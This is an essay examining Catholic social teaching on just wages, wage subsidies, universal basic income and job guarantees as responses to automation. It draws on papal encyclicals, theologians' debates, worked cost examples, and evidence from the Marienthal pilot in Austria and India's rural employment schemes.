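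The reassuring results may not hold under automation, because they depend on workers being worth more to the firm than it pays them. No employer will for long pay a worker more than it would cost to replace him with a machine, so the wage the law can safely require falls as machines get cheaper. *People Versus Machines* (Lordan and Neumark, 2018) found signs of this in American data from 1980 to 2015. Increases in the minimum wage reduced low-skilled workers' share of the jobs that machines could do, and made people in those jobs more likely to end up out of work or in worse jobs.

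Hunnes (2022), in *Wages, Work, and the Catholic Social Teaching*, reviews the standard objections to a living wage and concludes that no economic argument undercuts the need for one, because the question is mainly moral. He is right about the need, which remains when a family's only wage-earner loses his job to a machine, but a rule about what employers must pay their staff no longer helps that family.

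### The indirect employer

John Paul II offered a way to extend the duty beyond the firm. In section 17 of *Laborem Exercens* he distinguished the direct employer, who signs the contract, from the indirect employer, meaning all the people and institutions that shape its terms. He put the state first among these, and also included collective agreements and multinational companies. In his example from international trade, companies in rich countries charge as much as they can for their products and pay as little as they can for raw materials, and employers in poor countries then set conditions below what their workers need. He added that the indirect employer's role does not absolve the direct employer.

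In section 18 of *Laborem Exercens*, John Paul II gave the indirect employer the task of acting against unemployment. He based the duty to pay unemployment benefits on the common use of goods, and therefore on the right to life and subsistence, rather than on the unemployed person's past contributions. In section 19 he called wages a "practical means" by which most people get access to goods meant for everyone. If wages no longer provide that access, those who can provide it in another way still have a duty to do so.

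He applied this reasoning to families. A family can receive enough through a single salary that supports the whole household, or through a lower salary together with family allowances or grants to mothers who stay at home with their children. The second method solves a problem that had troubled Ryan. A worker's needs grow with the number of children but the value of the work does not, so employers who had to pay according to need would prefer to hire single people. Ryan proposed paying single men as much as fathers, which is expensive. With allowances, the employer pays the same wage for the same work and the community helps support the children. By 1981, a pope had accepted that someone other than the employer could provide part of what justice requires for a worker's family.

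### A worked example

Suppose a family needs 2,400 a month, and the father earns it by checking invoices. A machine can do the work equally well for 1,500. An employer who keeps paying 2,400 spends 900 a month more than the machine would cost, and rivals who have bought one can undercut him. Ryan would first ask whether the employer could pay the 900 out of his profits, and a firm with few competitors might manage it for years. Otherwise, someone else must supply the 900 or the father will lose his job.

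A family allowance might be enough. If 1,000 of the 2,400 is the cost of the children and the community pays it, the father needs a wage of only 1,400, which is less than the machine costs. But machines get cheaper:

| Monthly cost of the machine | Amount others must supply | Share of the 2,400 that is a transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,500 | 900 | 37.5% |
| 900 | 1,500 | 62.5% |
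| 300 | 2,100 | 87.5% |

When the machine costs 300, the family allowance covers less than half of the gap. The government could pay the whole 2,100 as a wage subsidy, which tops up workers' earnings or refunds employers part of the cost of employing them.

The example assumes that the father cannot earn more elsewhere. In a hard transition he eventually could, so the subsidy would have to last only until he found a better-paid job. In a lasting shortage of jobs, the subsidy might have to continue until he retired.

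Subsidising him can still be cheaper than replacing him. While he keeps the job, the employer and the taxpayers together spend 2,400 a month. If he loses it and the taxpayers support his family anyway, they spend 2,400 plus the cost of the machine. His work therefore saves them whatever the machine would cost. If that is 1,500 a month, the saving is substantial, but if it is 300, he saves them less than 2 an hour over a 160-hour month. If he would otherwise have spent those hours looking after his sick mother, the community may well be worse off when he keeps the job.

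Subsidies also encourage employers to pay less than they could. The Webbs complained, in Hammond's account, that firms paying less than a worker's keep were living off whoever made up the difference. Openly subsidised wages carry the same risk. Rothstein (2010), in *Is the EITC as Good as an NIT?*, simulated the effects of the American tax credit for low-paid workers and estimated that an extra dollar of spending raised workers' incomes by only 73 cents, because employers could pay lower wages. A government could limit this by adding a minimum wage, but to protect the job it would have to set the minimum no higher than the cost of the machine, which varies by task and may fall every year.

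### The work requirement

Instead of the 2,100 subsidy, the government could pay a basic income of the same amount, which is a regular payment without a work requirement. If the father works, he has 2,400 under either policy, with 300 from the employer and 2,100 from the government. If he stops, he has nothing under the subsidy and 2,100 under the basic income. A basic income also goes to people with good salaries, so it needs much more tax revenue, but for this family the work requirement is almost the only difference.

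The work requirement matters more as machines get cheaper. When the machine costs 1,500, an unconditional payment equal to the subsidy would be 900, and the father would have to work anyway because his family could not live on that. If the payment rose to 2,100, they nearly could. So by about the time the requirement begins to determine whether people work, their work is worth very little to anyone else.

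Leo XIV gives some support to both policies. He wants each person to live with dignity through his or her own work (*Magnifica Humanitas*, paragraph 149), and he gives the state a duty to support businesses by creating conditions that favour employment (paragraph 168). Both passages fit a wage subsidy, although a man who receives seven-eighths of his income from taxpayers lives only in small part through his own work. Leo also asks for progressive redistribution and "new rights of access to essential goods" (paragraph 153), and he does not limit these to people with jobs.

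### What remains of the exchange

Under the just wage, the employer has always owed the worker for his labour, but the family's needs determine how much. In paragraph 68, Pius XI rejected the idea that labour must be paid what its products are worth. He was arguing against workers who claimed the whole product, but the principle also protects people whose product is worth little. If people deserved exactly what they produce, the invoice checker would be owed 300, whereas Catholic teaching still supports his claim to 2,400.

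The father is still owed 2,400, but his employer no longer owes all of it. An employer can owe only what he can pay, and competition from the machine limits that to 300. With or without a job, the father would have a claim on the community for the other 2,100, on the same grounds John Paul II gave for unemployment benefits. Most of his "wage" would then be his share in goods meant for everyone, and the employer would merely deliver it.

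Making the payment conditional on work therefore needs a separate justification, and one candidate is fairness. People often argue against unconditional payments by quoting Saint Paul, who told the Thessalonians that anyone who will not work should not eat. In paragraph 57 of *Quadragesimo Anno*, Pius XI answered that Paul was rebuking people who could and should work but lived at others' expense, and that Paul never taught that only labour entitles a person to an income. The complaint about living at others' expense also weakens as machines get cheaper. In the example, the father costs other people only 300 a month more when he is idle than when he is working.

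The remaining justification for a subsidy is that work is good for the person who does it. That might be reason enough if the job used his judgement and somebody needed the result. The argument is weaker for a man who knows that a machine could check the invoices for 300 and that his employer keeps him on because of the subsidy. He would have the routine and company of a job but would not contribute much. A government that took this argument seriously would subsidise work that people still want from other people, such as care, and would have little reason to protect jobs just because machines had recently made them unprofitable.

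John Paul II also treated the just wage as the key test of a whole economic system, but mass automation would make that test unreliable. A country could pass it by paying its few remaining employees well while most adults had no wage. By his reasoning, wages matter because they give people access to the goods of the earth, which suggests checking that access directly where most people have no wages. Leo XIV moves partly in this direction in paragraph 37, where he says automation must be judged by people's real chance of taking part in society as well as by sufficient pay.

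In paragraph 162 he adds a warning that applies to large wage subsidies. He writes that justice concerns every stage of economic activity, and that politicians should not treat it as sharing out wealth after others have produced it. A family that depends on taxpayers for 2,100 of its 2,400 a month is in a weak position by that standard, because a new government could cut the payment and the father could not replace it by working harder.

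## Basic income: the Catholic cases for and against

A wage subsidy becomes a basic income if the government drops the work requirement and pays everybody. Many governments already guarantee a minimum income by topping up the incomes of poor households. The economist Philip Booth, in *Should the Universal Church support a universal basic income?*, insists that a basic income is different because the state provides the first part of everyone's income instead of making up a shortfall afterward.

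*Universal Basic Income and Work in Catholic Social Thought*, by the theologian Kate Ward (2020), lists several widely varied proposals. Andrew Yang, who sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, wanted to pay American adults $1,000 a month. The libertarian writer Charles Murray proposed the same amount, but would have abolished all means-tested benefits and made people spend $3,000 of the money on health insurance. In 2002 the economist Charles Clark designed a scheme for Ireland at the request of a Christian organisation there. It would have paid 110 euros a week to each adult under 65 and 43 euros for each child, and kept public health care. A poor family could gain from one of these schemes and lose from another, so a Catholic can't judge "basic income" without asking what it would replace.

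### What popes have said about it

In May 2017 Pope Francis visited a steelworks in Genoa, where a union representative asked him about new technology and insecure jobs. In *Encounter with Representatives of the World of Work*, Francis (2017) attacked what he called the ideology of a world where half or two-thirds of workers have jobs and the rest live on benefits. He said the goal should be "work for all" rather than "income for all". He imagined a person whom the state pensions off at 35 or 40, and who has enough to eat and can support a family but lacks dignity because he does not work. Francis concluded that a monthly cheque does not solve the problem.

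Three years later he seemed to change his mind. On Easter Sunday 2020, during the first COVID lockdowns, he wrote to the popular movements, which organise street vendors, waste collectors, small farmers and other people without formal jobs. Many of these workers had no steady income and could not go out to earn one. In *Letter of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Popular Movements*, Francis (2020) wrote, "This may be the time to consider a universal basic wage". He said it would "acknowledge and dignify" their essential tasks and achieve the ideal of "no worker without rights".

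The Jesuit magazine *America* first reported Francis's proposal as a call for a universal basic income. Clarke (2020), who wrote the report, notes that the Spanish phrase Francis used, *salario universal*, usually means that. The next day the magazine published a correction from Cardinal Michael Czerny, a Vatican official who worked on migration and development. Czerny said that Francis was thinking of Argentina's waste collectors and wanted public recognition, some basic rights and a stable wage for people like them. He said the proposal "refers only to informal workers".

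Czerny's reading fits the letter better. Francis was addressing people who already worked, and he presented the payment as recognition of what they did. Someone who did nothing would have had no obvious claim to it. But Booth treats the letter as a tentative proposal for a basic income, so he was probably criticising a policy that Francis had not yet proposed.

Francis did propose a universal basic income soon afterwards. In *Let Us Dream* (December 2020), written with the journalist Austen Ivereigh, he said it was time to explore the idea, which he described as a flat, unconditional payment to all citizens. He returned to it in October 2021 in another message to the popular movements, asking for "a basic income (the UBI) or salary" that would give everyone in the world access to basic necessities (*Video Message of the Holy Father Francis*, 2021). Czerny's restriction to informal workers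 cannot apply to "everyone in the world". The mechanism is less clear, because the message also uses the terms "universal wage" and "minimum income", and a top-up for poor households could also guarantee everyone the necessities. The book's description of a flat payment to all citizens removes most of that doubt.

Pope Francis wanted governments to fund a basic income through taxes without unbearably burdening the middle class. He paired it with a shorter working day to spread jobs among more people, and called both measures necessary but insufficient. Two days before making this proposal, he told a business conference in Argentina in a message that subsidies are sometimes absolutely necessary for a family to survive but that job creation helps it thrive, according to America (2021). Vatican News (2024) reported that he renewed his call for a universal basic income in September 2024, so that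 automation and artificial intelligence would not deprive anyone of basic necessities. He said this was more than compassion and called it "strict justice".

These statements conflict less than they appear to. In Genoa, Francis rejected a society that pays a large part of its workforce not to work. In 2021 he wanted an income floor for people who mostly do work, but for little money and without security. He did not discuss what he would want if many people had no other income.

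One pope, Francis, has endorsed a basic income, and none appears to have rejected it as such. But he did so in speeches and a book, which carry much less authority than encyclicals, and his encyclicals are more restrictive. In paragraph 128 of *Laudato Si'*, he wrote that helping the poor financially must always be a "provisional solution" to pressing needs, and that the broader aim should be a dignified life through work. He repeated the passage in *Fratelli Tutti*, his encyclical on fraternity, in October 2020, six months after the Easter letter. Its appearance in two encyclicals suggests that Catholics owe more assent to this limit on financial aid than to the idea of a basic income, which remains a matter of prudential judgement.

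Leo XIV keeps the limit but words it differently. In paragraph 149 of *Magnifica Humanitas* he accepts that financial aid may be needed in emergencies, but says it "cannot become the sole response". In paragraph 153 he asks for new rights of access to essential goods, which could mean a basic income but could also mean free health care. Since then he has mostly talked about jobs. According to Open Magazine, he said in Argentina in November 2026 that people's ability to find work should be one measure of how well an economic model serves them. Some secular readers see more in the encyclical. The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, finds in it the idea of "pre-distribution", which usually means spreading wealth more widely at the outset so that governments have less to redistribute later.

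### A claim that comes before any job

Catholic supporters of a basic income start from the universal destination of goods, the principle that everyone has a claim on some of the earth's goods, whether or not an employer hires them. John Paul II used this principle to justify unemployment benefits. A basic income extends it to people who have never had a job or do not want one.

In an essay for the Berkley Center, a research centre on religion at Georgetown University, Ward distinguishes the human duty to work from the human right to have basic needs met, although people often conflate the two. Catholic teaching does not make the right conditional on the duty. Other rights work the same way. A citizen who dodges jury service has failed in a duty but still has a right to a fair trial.

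Ward also argues that all wealth is partly social, because anyone who gets rich relies on the efforts of other people, living and dead. In 2021, Francis similarly described today's huge fortunes as the fruit of work, research and invention by thousands of people over generations. Francis (2024), in *Encontro de Movimentos Populares*, was harsher, telling the popular movements that great fortunes often have little to do with merit and come from inheritance, exploitation, speculation or tax evasion. He said that all goods have a universal destination because they all derive from creation. Leo XIV applies this principle to technology in paragraph 67 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, a passage that the Earth Charter, an international sustainability initiative, has taken up. He writes that where a few people control the new technological goods without adequate sharing, the result "contradicts the universal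 destination of goods".

Booth finds an older papal text that seems to count against a basic income. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Paine and Thomas Spence argued for regular payments because they thought everyone should share in the value of land. Leo XIII seems to reject their argument in paragraph 10 of *Rerum Novarum*, where he says a farmer's work changes the soil so completely that nobody can separate the improvement from the land. But Leo was defending private ownership against people who wanted to abolish it. A government that taxes the yield of a field and shares out the proceeds still leaves the farmer owning the field. Leo accepted taxation and objected only when it was excessive (paragraph 47). His argument is also weaker for a city plot whose price doubles because the council built a railway station next to it, since the owner did nothing to improve the plot.

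The principle does not settle how people should receive their share, which a government could provide as cash, land, free schooling or a job. Ward favours cash mainly because people know what they need. American food benefits restrict what a family can buy, whereas people could use a basic income to buy food, repair a car, save or help a neighbour in trouble. She considers this an application of subsidiarity, though opponents appeal to the same principle. She also calls basic income one promising way among others to live out Catholic values, which seems right. The universal destination of goods gives people a strong claim to the necessities, but it does not establish that the state must provide them through an equal payment to every adult.

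### Unpaid care

Conor Kelly, another American theologian, thinks critics misread what people would do with the money. In *Freedom from, Freedom for* (2020), he starts from a common finding in early trials that parents, especially mothers, cut their hours of paid work. Critics see this as the idleness they feared, but Kelly thinks it may mean that parents who always wanted more time with their children can finally afford it. The trials have to settle how often that is the reason and how large the effect is. John Paul II's definition of work includes caring for children, so a mother who gives up ten hours a week at a supermarket checkout to look after her toddler has not reduced her work.

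Citing the theologian Christine Firer Hinze, Ward adds that Americans struggle to see the value of family care because it is unpaid, even though it also benefits people outside the family. For example, a childless pensioner will one day depend on nurses whom other people raised.

A basic income supports carers without recognising their work, because it pays everybody the same. A woman who nurses her father gets no more than her brother, who plays video games. Ward partly accepts this objection, saying that a basic income is best understood as a community's support for families in general rather than as pay for parents. A carer's allowance, or a version of the wage Francis proposed in 2020, would recognise the daughter's care more directly, but officials would have to decide who counts as a carer and check claims. A friend who drops in every evening or a grandmother who takes the children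 three days a week might not qualify, whereas both would receive a basic income, as would the brother.

Kelly makes a similar case for leisure, which he regards as a good in itself. Many people have to choose between money and time, and he thinks a basic income would free more of them from that choice. Josef Pieper would have welcomed this argument more than a pope worried about forced inactivity would.

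### The power to refuse

Kelly's other argument is that a basic income would help people in bad jobs. He writes that employers have almost unilateral power to set the conditions of employment. A worker with an income to fall back on could take longer to choose a job, and might pick work that serves her neighbours and suits her better.

Leo XIII called a worker who accepts low pay out of necessity a victim of force, and his remedy was to require a just wage. A basic income would instead remove the necessity, so workers could agree to a wage more freely.

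In Genoa, Francis gave the example of a young woman who spoke several languages and had applied for an office job. The man hiring offered her about 800 euros a month for ten or eleven hours a day. When she questioned the pay, he told her to look at the line of people behind her and said she could go if she didn't like it. Francis called this blackmail. With a basic income, some of the applicants could have turned the job down, and the employer would probably have had to improve the offer. Francis rejected "income for all" as a goal in the same conversation, but he did not connect the two subjects. He did connect them in *Let Us Dream*, where he said that one reason to consider a basic income was that it would give people the power to refuse jobs that trap them in poverty.

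But a threat to walk out works only if the employer needs workers. If software can serve the customers in four languages for 300 euros a month, he will let every applicant walk away. The argument is therefore strongest during a hard transition, or in a lasting shortage of jobs where most of those left are bad ones that people still have to do. If most paid work ended, there would be few bad jobs to refuse, and supporters would have to rely instead on the universal destination of goods.

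### What $1,000 a month would cost

The Census Bureau estimated that about 267 million adults lived in the United States in mid-2024. A basic income of $12,000 a year for each of them would cost about $3.2 trillion annually. That is roughly 60% of all federal tax revenue in fiscal year 2025, which was about $5.2 trillion.

This gross cost greatly overstates what taxpayers would lose, because they would also receive the basic income. Suppose the government pays for the scheme with an extra 20% tax on all other income, and consider two married couples.

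| | Couple earning $40,000 | Couple earning $200,000 | Both couples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic income received | $24,000 | $24,000 | $48,000 |
| Extra tax paid | $8,000 | $40,000 | $48,000 |
| Net gain or loss | +$16,000 | −$16,000 | 0 |

The gross cost for the two couples is $48,000, and the tax exactly covers it. But only $16,000 moves from one couple to the other. The other $32,000 comes back as tax from the same couple that received it. A couple earning $120,000 would receive $24,000 and pay $24,000 in tax, leaving its income unchanged. For the whole country, the net cost would depend on the tax the government chose and on how unequal incomes were.

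The net figure can also mislead, because both couples now face a tax rate 20 points higher on every additional dollar, even the couple that gains from the scheme. Some people would respond by working less or hiding income. Booth quotes the British economist John Kay, who thinks that a basic income high enough to be a serious alternative to low-paid work is "impossibly expensive", and that any affordable one would be too low. The $12,000 in the American example is close to the level at which a basic income becomes a serious alternative. A full-time job at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour pays about $15,000 a year, so $12,000 would be an alternative for a frugal person but a poor one for anyone with high rent. Kay is right that the tax rate has to be high, but whether it is impossibly high depends on how people react to it, not on the gross cost alone.

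The calculation also assumes that people earn wages the government can tax. Most people still would in a hard transition. If most paid work ended, a tax on wages would raise very little, and the money would have to come from the owners of the machines or from a fund that held shares in them. An economy with such capable machines might be rich enough to pay more than $1,000 a month, but only if the government could collect from the owners.

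### Cloutier's objection

The moral theologian David Cloutier grants that supporters of a universal basic income mean well, but has called the idea "an enormous mistake" because it shows no preferential option for the poor, the Catholic principle that a society should attend first to the needs of the poor. A government should presumably spend money on people who need it, but a basic income pays a cleaner and a billionaire the same amount. Kelly, who quotes Cloutier's remark, considers this the most challenging objection for Catholic supporters.

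Part of the answer is that the tax takes back the billionaire's cheque. In the example above, the richer couple receives $24,000 but still ends up $16,000 worse off, all of which goes to the poorer couple. The government could get the same result without sending the rich any cheques, by promising $24,000 to a couple with no earnings and reducing the payment by 20 cents for every dollar the couple earned. The payment would stop at $120,000, and couples above that level would pay a 20% tax on the excess. Economists call this a negative income tax. Neither scheme favours the rich, and because each couple would have the same money under both, anyone who objects to one on that ground should also object to the other.

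This deals with the billionaire but not with middle-income couples. Suppose the government reduced the payment by 60 cents for each dollar earned instead of 20. A couple without earnings would still get $24,000, but a couple earning $40,000 would get nothing instead of gaining $16,000. The scheme would need far less tax, and the government could spend some of the saving on people with the greatest needs, such as those with severe disabilities. Cloutier could reasonably say that a preference for the poor requires this.

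Such targeting also burdens the poor. A cleaner who took an extra shift would keep only 40 cents of each extra dollar she earned, before any other taxes, so she would have good reason to turn it down. She would also have to report every change in her earnings. Giving the most to the poorest people therefore conflicts with letting them keep what they earn, and the preferential option for the poor does not settle which should come first.

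Kelly gives Cloutier a different reply. He thinks the objection assumes that a basic income would replace existing aid to the poor, and that governments could strengthen that aid without extending it to everyone. He disputes both assumptions. He argues that means-tested programmes reduce poverty less effectively than universal ones, and quotes the Quaker activist George Lakey as saying that countries abolish poverty through universal services. The usual explanation is that voters protect programmes they use themselves. But a basic income provides cash rather than services, so a country could follow Lakey's advice by giving everyone health care and child care without paying a basic income.

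Kelly's first point matters more. Under a scheme like Murray's, a disabled woman whose current benefits are worth $20,000 a year would lose them and receive $12,000. Cloutier is right about a scheme like that, and taxing billionaires would not make up the woman's loss. The British theologian Malcolm Torry, whom Ward also discusses, would keep some means-tested benefits and treat the National Health Service separately. His version costs more but is much easier to defend on Catholic grounds. Kelly says that some versions of basic income would fit the tradition far better than others, but he does not claim that the tradition supports basic income unambiguously.

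### Booth's objections

Beyond the cost, Booth argues that a basic income gets the order of responsibility wrong. People first share what they have within their families, where one adult may earn while another runs the home, and children and grandparents may earn nothing. In his view, the state should help only when a family cannot manage, and even then it should help the family as a unit. He cites paragraph 14 of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII reserves public aid for families in extreme distress. A basic income reverses this order by paying individuals first, whatever their families have. Booth complains that it could tax a family of modest means to pay an adult with no earnings in a wealthy household.

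The tax-back answer covers some of this. A banker's husband who stays at home would receive $12,000, but at a flat 20% the banker would pay far more than that in extra tax, so the household would not be taking money from a bus driver. Booth could accept this arithmetic and still object that the state would be the provider of first resort. A supporter's best reply is that a payment to individuals would reach the husband even if the banker is stingy or controlling and he has no other money of his own. Booth accepts that the state must step in when families treat a member unjustly, but somebody has to find out first, and many people would rather endure the situation than report it to an official.

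Booth also says that Catholic teaching has never gone beyond contingent help for families in need, or support for voluntary bodies that give such help. This is slightly too strong, because John Paul II approved of family allowances, which depend on the number of children or other dependants rather than on need. But these allowances are still conditional, so Booth is right that an unconditional payment to every adult would be a radical innovation if it entered official teaching.

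Booth quotes the Catholic Labour politician Jon Cruddas, who called basic income "the ultimate triumph of the individual" and complained that it explicitly rewards people who choose not to work. Ward answers that few recipients in trials have left paid work altogether, and that the duty to work, as John Paul II understood it, did not require having a paid job. People who gave up their jobs would mostly care for relatives, volunteer, look after their homes and gardens, or build up their communities.

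Ward's account of the duty is sound, but her forecast may be too hopeful. Some people would do nothing useful, and by Catholic standards they would be failing in a duty. The dispute is over whether the state should enforce that duty by withholding the means to live. Governments leave many serious duties unenforced, such as the duty of adult children to visit their parents, because enforcement would be intrusive or cruel. But the bus driver's taxes help pay for someone else's idleness, and he has some right to complain, at least while the economy still needs people to drive buses. Ward and Booth both argue from Catholic principles, and I don't think either principle outweighs the other.

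Booth's practical objections are strongest for poor countries. In some parts of Asia and Africa the vast majority of workers have no proper contract, which is the problem Francis wanted to solve. But a government that cannot tell what people earn cannot easily tax them, so it has no way to raise the huge sums a basic income needs. Booth thinks these countries first need functioning governments and courts that enforce contracts, and should meanwhile support mutual aid societies. Francis passes over this difficulty when he refers to "everyone in the world". Still, means-tested top-ups require a government to assess the incomes of the poor, whereas a basic income requires it to assess only the incomes of people it taxes. Booth admits that top-ups too are difficult in badly run states. A small universal payment, funded by foreign donors or by taxes on exported minerals, might be easier to run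 there than welfare systems like those of rich countries.

### When the emergency does not end

Francis and Leo XIV both treat financial aid as a response to urgent need, and work as the normal condition to which people return. This makes good sense in a hard transition. A translator who loses her job to software might need two years of support before she finds other work, and a temporary payment would fit either pope's description of aid.

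In a lasting shortage of jobs, a worker might need support for thirty years. It would be odd to call this an emergency, and the two popes' statements then have somewhat different implications. Francis wrote in *Laudato Si'* that aid must always be provisional, which limits how long it should last and is hard to reconcile with a permanent basic income. Leo XIV writes that aid cannot be the sole response, which is compatible with a permanent basic income as long as the government also helps people get access to work or another way to contribute.

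A supporter could reply that a basic income is not aid. If the goods of the earth belong in some sense to everyone, the payment is a share of them and, like a shareholder's dividend, need not be provisional. This is a fair account of why people would be entitled to the money. But Francis was worried about what happens to people who have an income and nothing to do, and calling the payment a share would not change their situation.

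It would also be a mistake to use Francis's worry as a reason to withhold the money. The man in his example, pensioned off at 35, lacks work, and taking away his cheque would make him poor without giving him any. If the jobs did not return, the restrictions in *Laudato Si'* and *Magnifica Humanitas* would be reasons to offer him something in addition to an income, and the most direct thing a government could offer is a job.

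## Guaranteed jobs

A job guarantee is a standing public offer of a paid job to anyone who wants one. Unlike a wage subsidy, it would also reach people no employer will hire, including those H. B. Lees Smith feared a minimum wage would shut out of work.

### What popes and bishops have said

The best papal support for a guarantee is in section 18 of *Laborem Exercens*. John Paul II wrote that the indirect employer, meaning above all the state, must first attend to "suitable employment for all who are capable of it". He said this requires overall planning of the kinds of work a society needs, and that the final responsibility lies with the state. He added that the planning must not turn into one-sided centralisation and must protect the initiative of individuals, free groups and local centres of work. John XXIII had likewise written in paragraph 18 of *Pacem in Terris* that people have a natural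 right both to the opportunity to work and to use their own initiative in it.

The American bishops were more specific in their 1986 pastoral letter *Economic Justice for All*, written when about 7% of American workers were unemployed. They called full employment the foundation of a just economy and employment a basic right. They recommended public jobs for the long-term unemployed and subsidies for private employers, and said there was plenty of work for these people to do, such as repairing bridges and parks, building cheap housing and expanding day care. These proposals would not have offered a job to everyone. The bishops also said their policy recommendations carried less moral authority than their principles.

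Paragraph 48 of John Paul II's *Centesimus Annus* (1991) seems to rule out a job guarantee. It says that a state could "directly ensure the right to work" for everyone only by running the whole economy and curbing people's freedom to act on their own initiative. John Paul II gave the main responsibility to individuals and associations. The state's duty was to create conditions in which businesses would offer jobs, and to support those businesses in a crisis. Leo XIV describes the state's duty in much the same way in paragraph 168 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, so advocates of a guarantee can't claim that he has endorsed one.

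John Paul II was writing just after the collapse of communism in eastern Europe. The Soviet government had guaranteed jobs by owning nearly every employer, and it prosecuted people who refused to work. A public job offer is different because nobody has to accept it and private firms carry on as before. His reason for rejecting a direct guarantee therefore does not apply to a modest one, even if his wording does. In the same paragraph, he allowed the state to step in under exceptional circumstances, when businesses and other groups cannot handle a task, but only for as short a time as possible.

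Offering publicly funded jobs, created by local organisations, to people whom employers have turned away for a year fits both encyclicals fairly well, though neither requires it. Mass automation might call for a permanent programme that employs a third of all adults, which would be much harder to reconcile with the 1991 encyclical.

### How a guarantee works

A government that guarantees jobs has to decide who is eligible, who creates the jobs, what they pay, who funds them and how people move on to ordinary employment. Two recent schemes, an Austrian pilot and India's new rural programme, made very different choices. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2025) evaluates the Austrian pilot. The Indian government set out its programme's terms in the Press Information Bureau's *Viksit Bharat-G RAM G Act, 2025* (2026).

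| | Gramatneusiedl, Austria, 2020–2024 | Rural India, since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is eligible | Residents unemployed for at least nine months | Rural households willing to do unskilled work |
| The offer | A job for up to three years | 125 days of work a year per household |
| Who creates the posts | A social enterprise, or ordinary firms with a subsidy | Mostly village councils |
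| Wage | The collectively agreed minimum, about €1,500 a month in 2020 | 300 to 450 rupees a day |
| Who pays | The public employment service | National and state governments |
| Exit to ordinary jobs | Training, counselling and subsidised placements | A 60-day pause when farms need labour |

The wage of a guaranteed job also matters to people who never take one. As Kasy and Lehner explain in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026), if anyone can get a public job at a certain wage, private employers have to offer at least as much or lose their staff. The same applies to working conditions. A warehouse worker whose employer sets a ruinous pace could leave for a job looking after the town's gardens. Conor Kelly hoped that a basic income would give workers this power to refuse bad work. A job guarantee would do so by offering them another job instead of a cash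 payment.

A high wage for guaranteed jobs would draw many people out of private jobs, including useful ones, while a very low wage would offer little protection. In *The Case for a Job Guarantee* (2020), the American economist Pavlina Tcherneva proposed jobs paying $15 an hour plus benefits, funded nationally and administered locally. National funding makes sense because a town's tax revenue falls in a slump, just when more of its people need jobs. Combining it with local administration would also fit John Paul II's view that the state should take responsibility without running everything.

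Some advocates expect most people in guaranteed jobs to move on to ordinary ones. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Ahammer, Halla and colleagues, 2026), a study of a temporary job guarantee, found some support for this. Participants gained mainly by moving into new firms and industries, not by staying in subsidised posts. The study found no sign that they had displaced other workers.

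### The experiment in Gramatneusiedl

In October 2020 the public employment service of Lower Austria began to offer a job to every resident of Gramatneusiedl, a small municipality near Vienna, who had been unemployed for at least nine months. The municipality includes Marienthal, a former factory settlement made famous by a study of mass unemployment in the 1930s. One of the unemployed residents, 60-year-old Werner V., had sent more than 600 job applications in three years, according to *Helping long-term unemployed people back into work*, an account by UKRI, Britain's public research funder.

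Participants first had about eight weeks of training and counselling. Some then joined ordinary firms, and the employment service paid all their labour costs for three months and 66% for the next nine. Most of those who found work joined a new social enterprise, where they renovated furniture, maintained public gardens, helped elderly residents and refurbished the local museum. Organisers adapted the posts to people's health, other obligations and previous jobs. Participants could turn down a job and keep their unemployment benefits, but Kasy and Lehner report that everyone offered a job after the training accepted it. Of the 112 people eligible over the whole programme, 80 found a job of some kind.

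Kasy and Lehner helped design the pilot so that they could measure its effects. They paired the first 62 participants by characteristics such as age, education and past unemployment, and chose at random which member of each pair would start first. The early group began starting jobs in December 2020. In February 2021, when the late group was still in training, the early group had an average income of €1,280 a month, compared with €888 in the late group. The early group also scored higher than the late group on 0-to-1 scales of well-being (0.73 against 0.58) and of the benefits people get from work, such as activity, social recognition and money (0.68 against 0.57). Anxiety, depression and physical health did not differ significantly between the groups.

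These differences probably understate what a job did for the people who had one, because the early group had been employed for only about half of its days. But only about 40 people answered these questions, and the improvements in daily structure and collective purpose, which are especially relevant to Leo XIV's worry about forced inactivity, were too small to distinguish from chance. The early group also had an extra €392 a month, so the experiment can't separate how much of the gain in well-being came from working and how much from the money.

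Critics of public job creation often expect it to displace ordinary jobs. Kasy and Lehner tested this by comparing Gramatneusiedl with a weighted average of similar municipalities. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5 percentage points, to less than 1% of the working-age population, and short-term unemployment showed no systematic rise. These results are encouraging, but total unemployment fell by only about one point, which was not unusual among the comparison towns. People who had recently lost a job also found work faster in Gramatneusiedl than elsewhere, so there was no sign that they stopped looking while they waited to qualify.

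The researchers also followed similar unemployed people in three of the comparison towns. Over three and a half years, participants in Gramatneusiedl were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for the others. Subsidised jobs account for more than nine-tenths of the difference. The guarantee moved few participants into unsubsidised jobs that they would not have found anyway.

Early estimates of the cost were too optimistic. INET Oxford (2023), an economics institute, forecast no net cost, because the programme would cost €29,841 per person a year and unemployment benefits about €30,000. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), in the version accepted by an economics journal, puts the cost at €237 per participant per month and the increase in participants' income at €102. By that estimate, the public spent €135 a month more per participant than participants gained in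 cash. This is a loss in purely financial terms, but if work has the value that the popes claim for it, €135 a month seems a low price for recognition, greater well-being and a repaired museum.

The pilot is weaker evidence about mass automation. It provided posts for 80 people in a place where most adults had ordinary jobs, and a small social enterprise could choose the most useful tasks that nobody was doing. It would be harder to find such tasks for thousands of people in the same district.

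### India's rural guarantee

India has tried a guarantee on a far larger scale. A 2005 law, usually known as MGNREGA, let every rural household demand 100 days of paid manual work a year. According to government figures in Deccan Chronicle's *MGNREGS Workdays Hit Decade Low of 43 in FY26* (2026), households averaged 43 days in the year to March 2026, and the average has not exceeded 52 in any year since 2008–09. Some families did not want 100 days, but others asked for work and didn't get it.

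Even so, the scheme helped poor people, partly by improving private jobs. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) studied a reform in the state of Andhra Pradesh that made the scheme's payments more reliable. Among the households that benefited, 86% of the extra income came from outside the scheme, because private wages and employment rose. The offer of public work seems to have strengthened workers' position, roughly as Kasy and Lehner argue it would.

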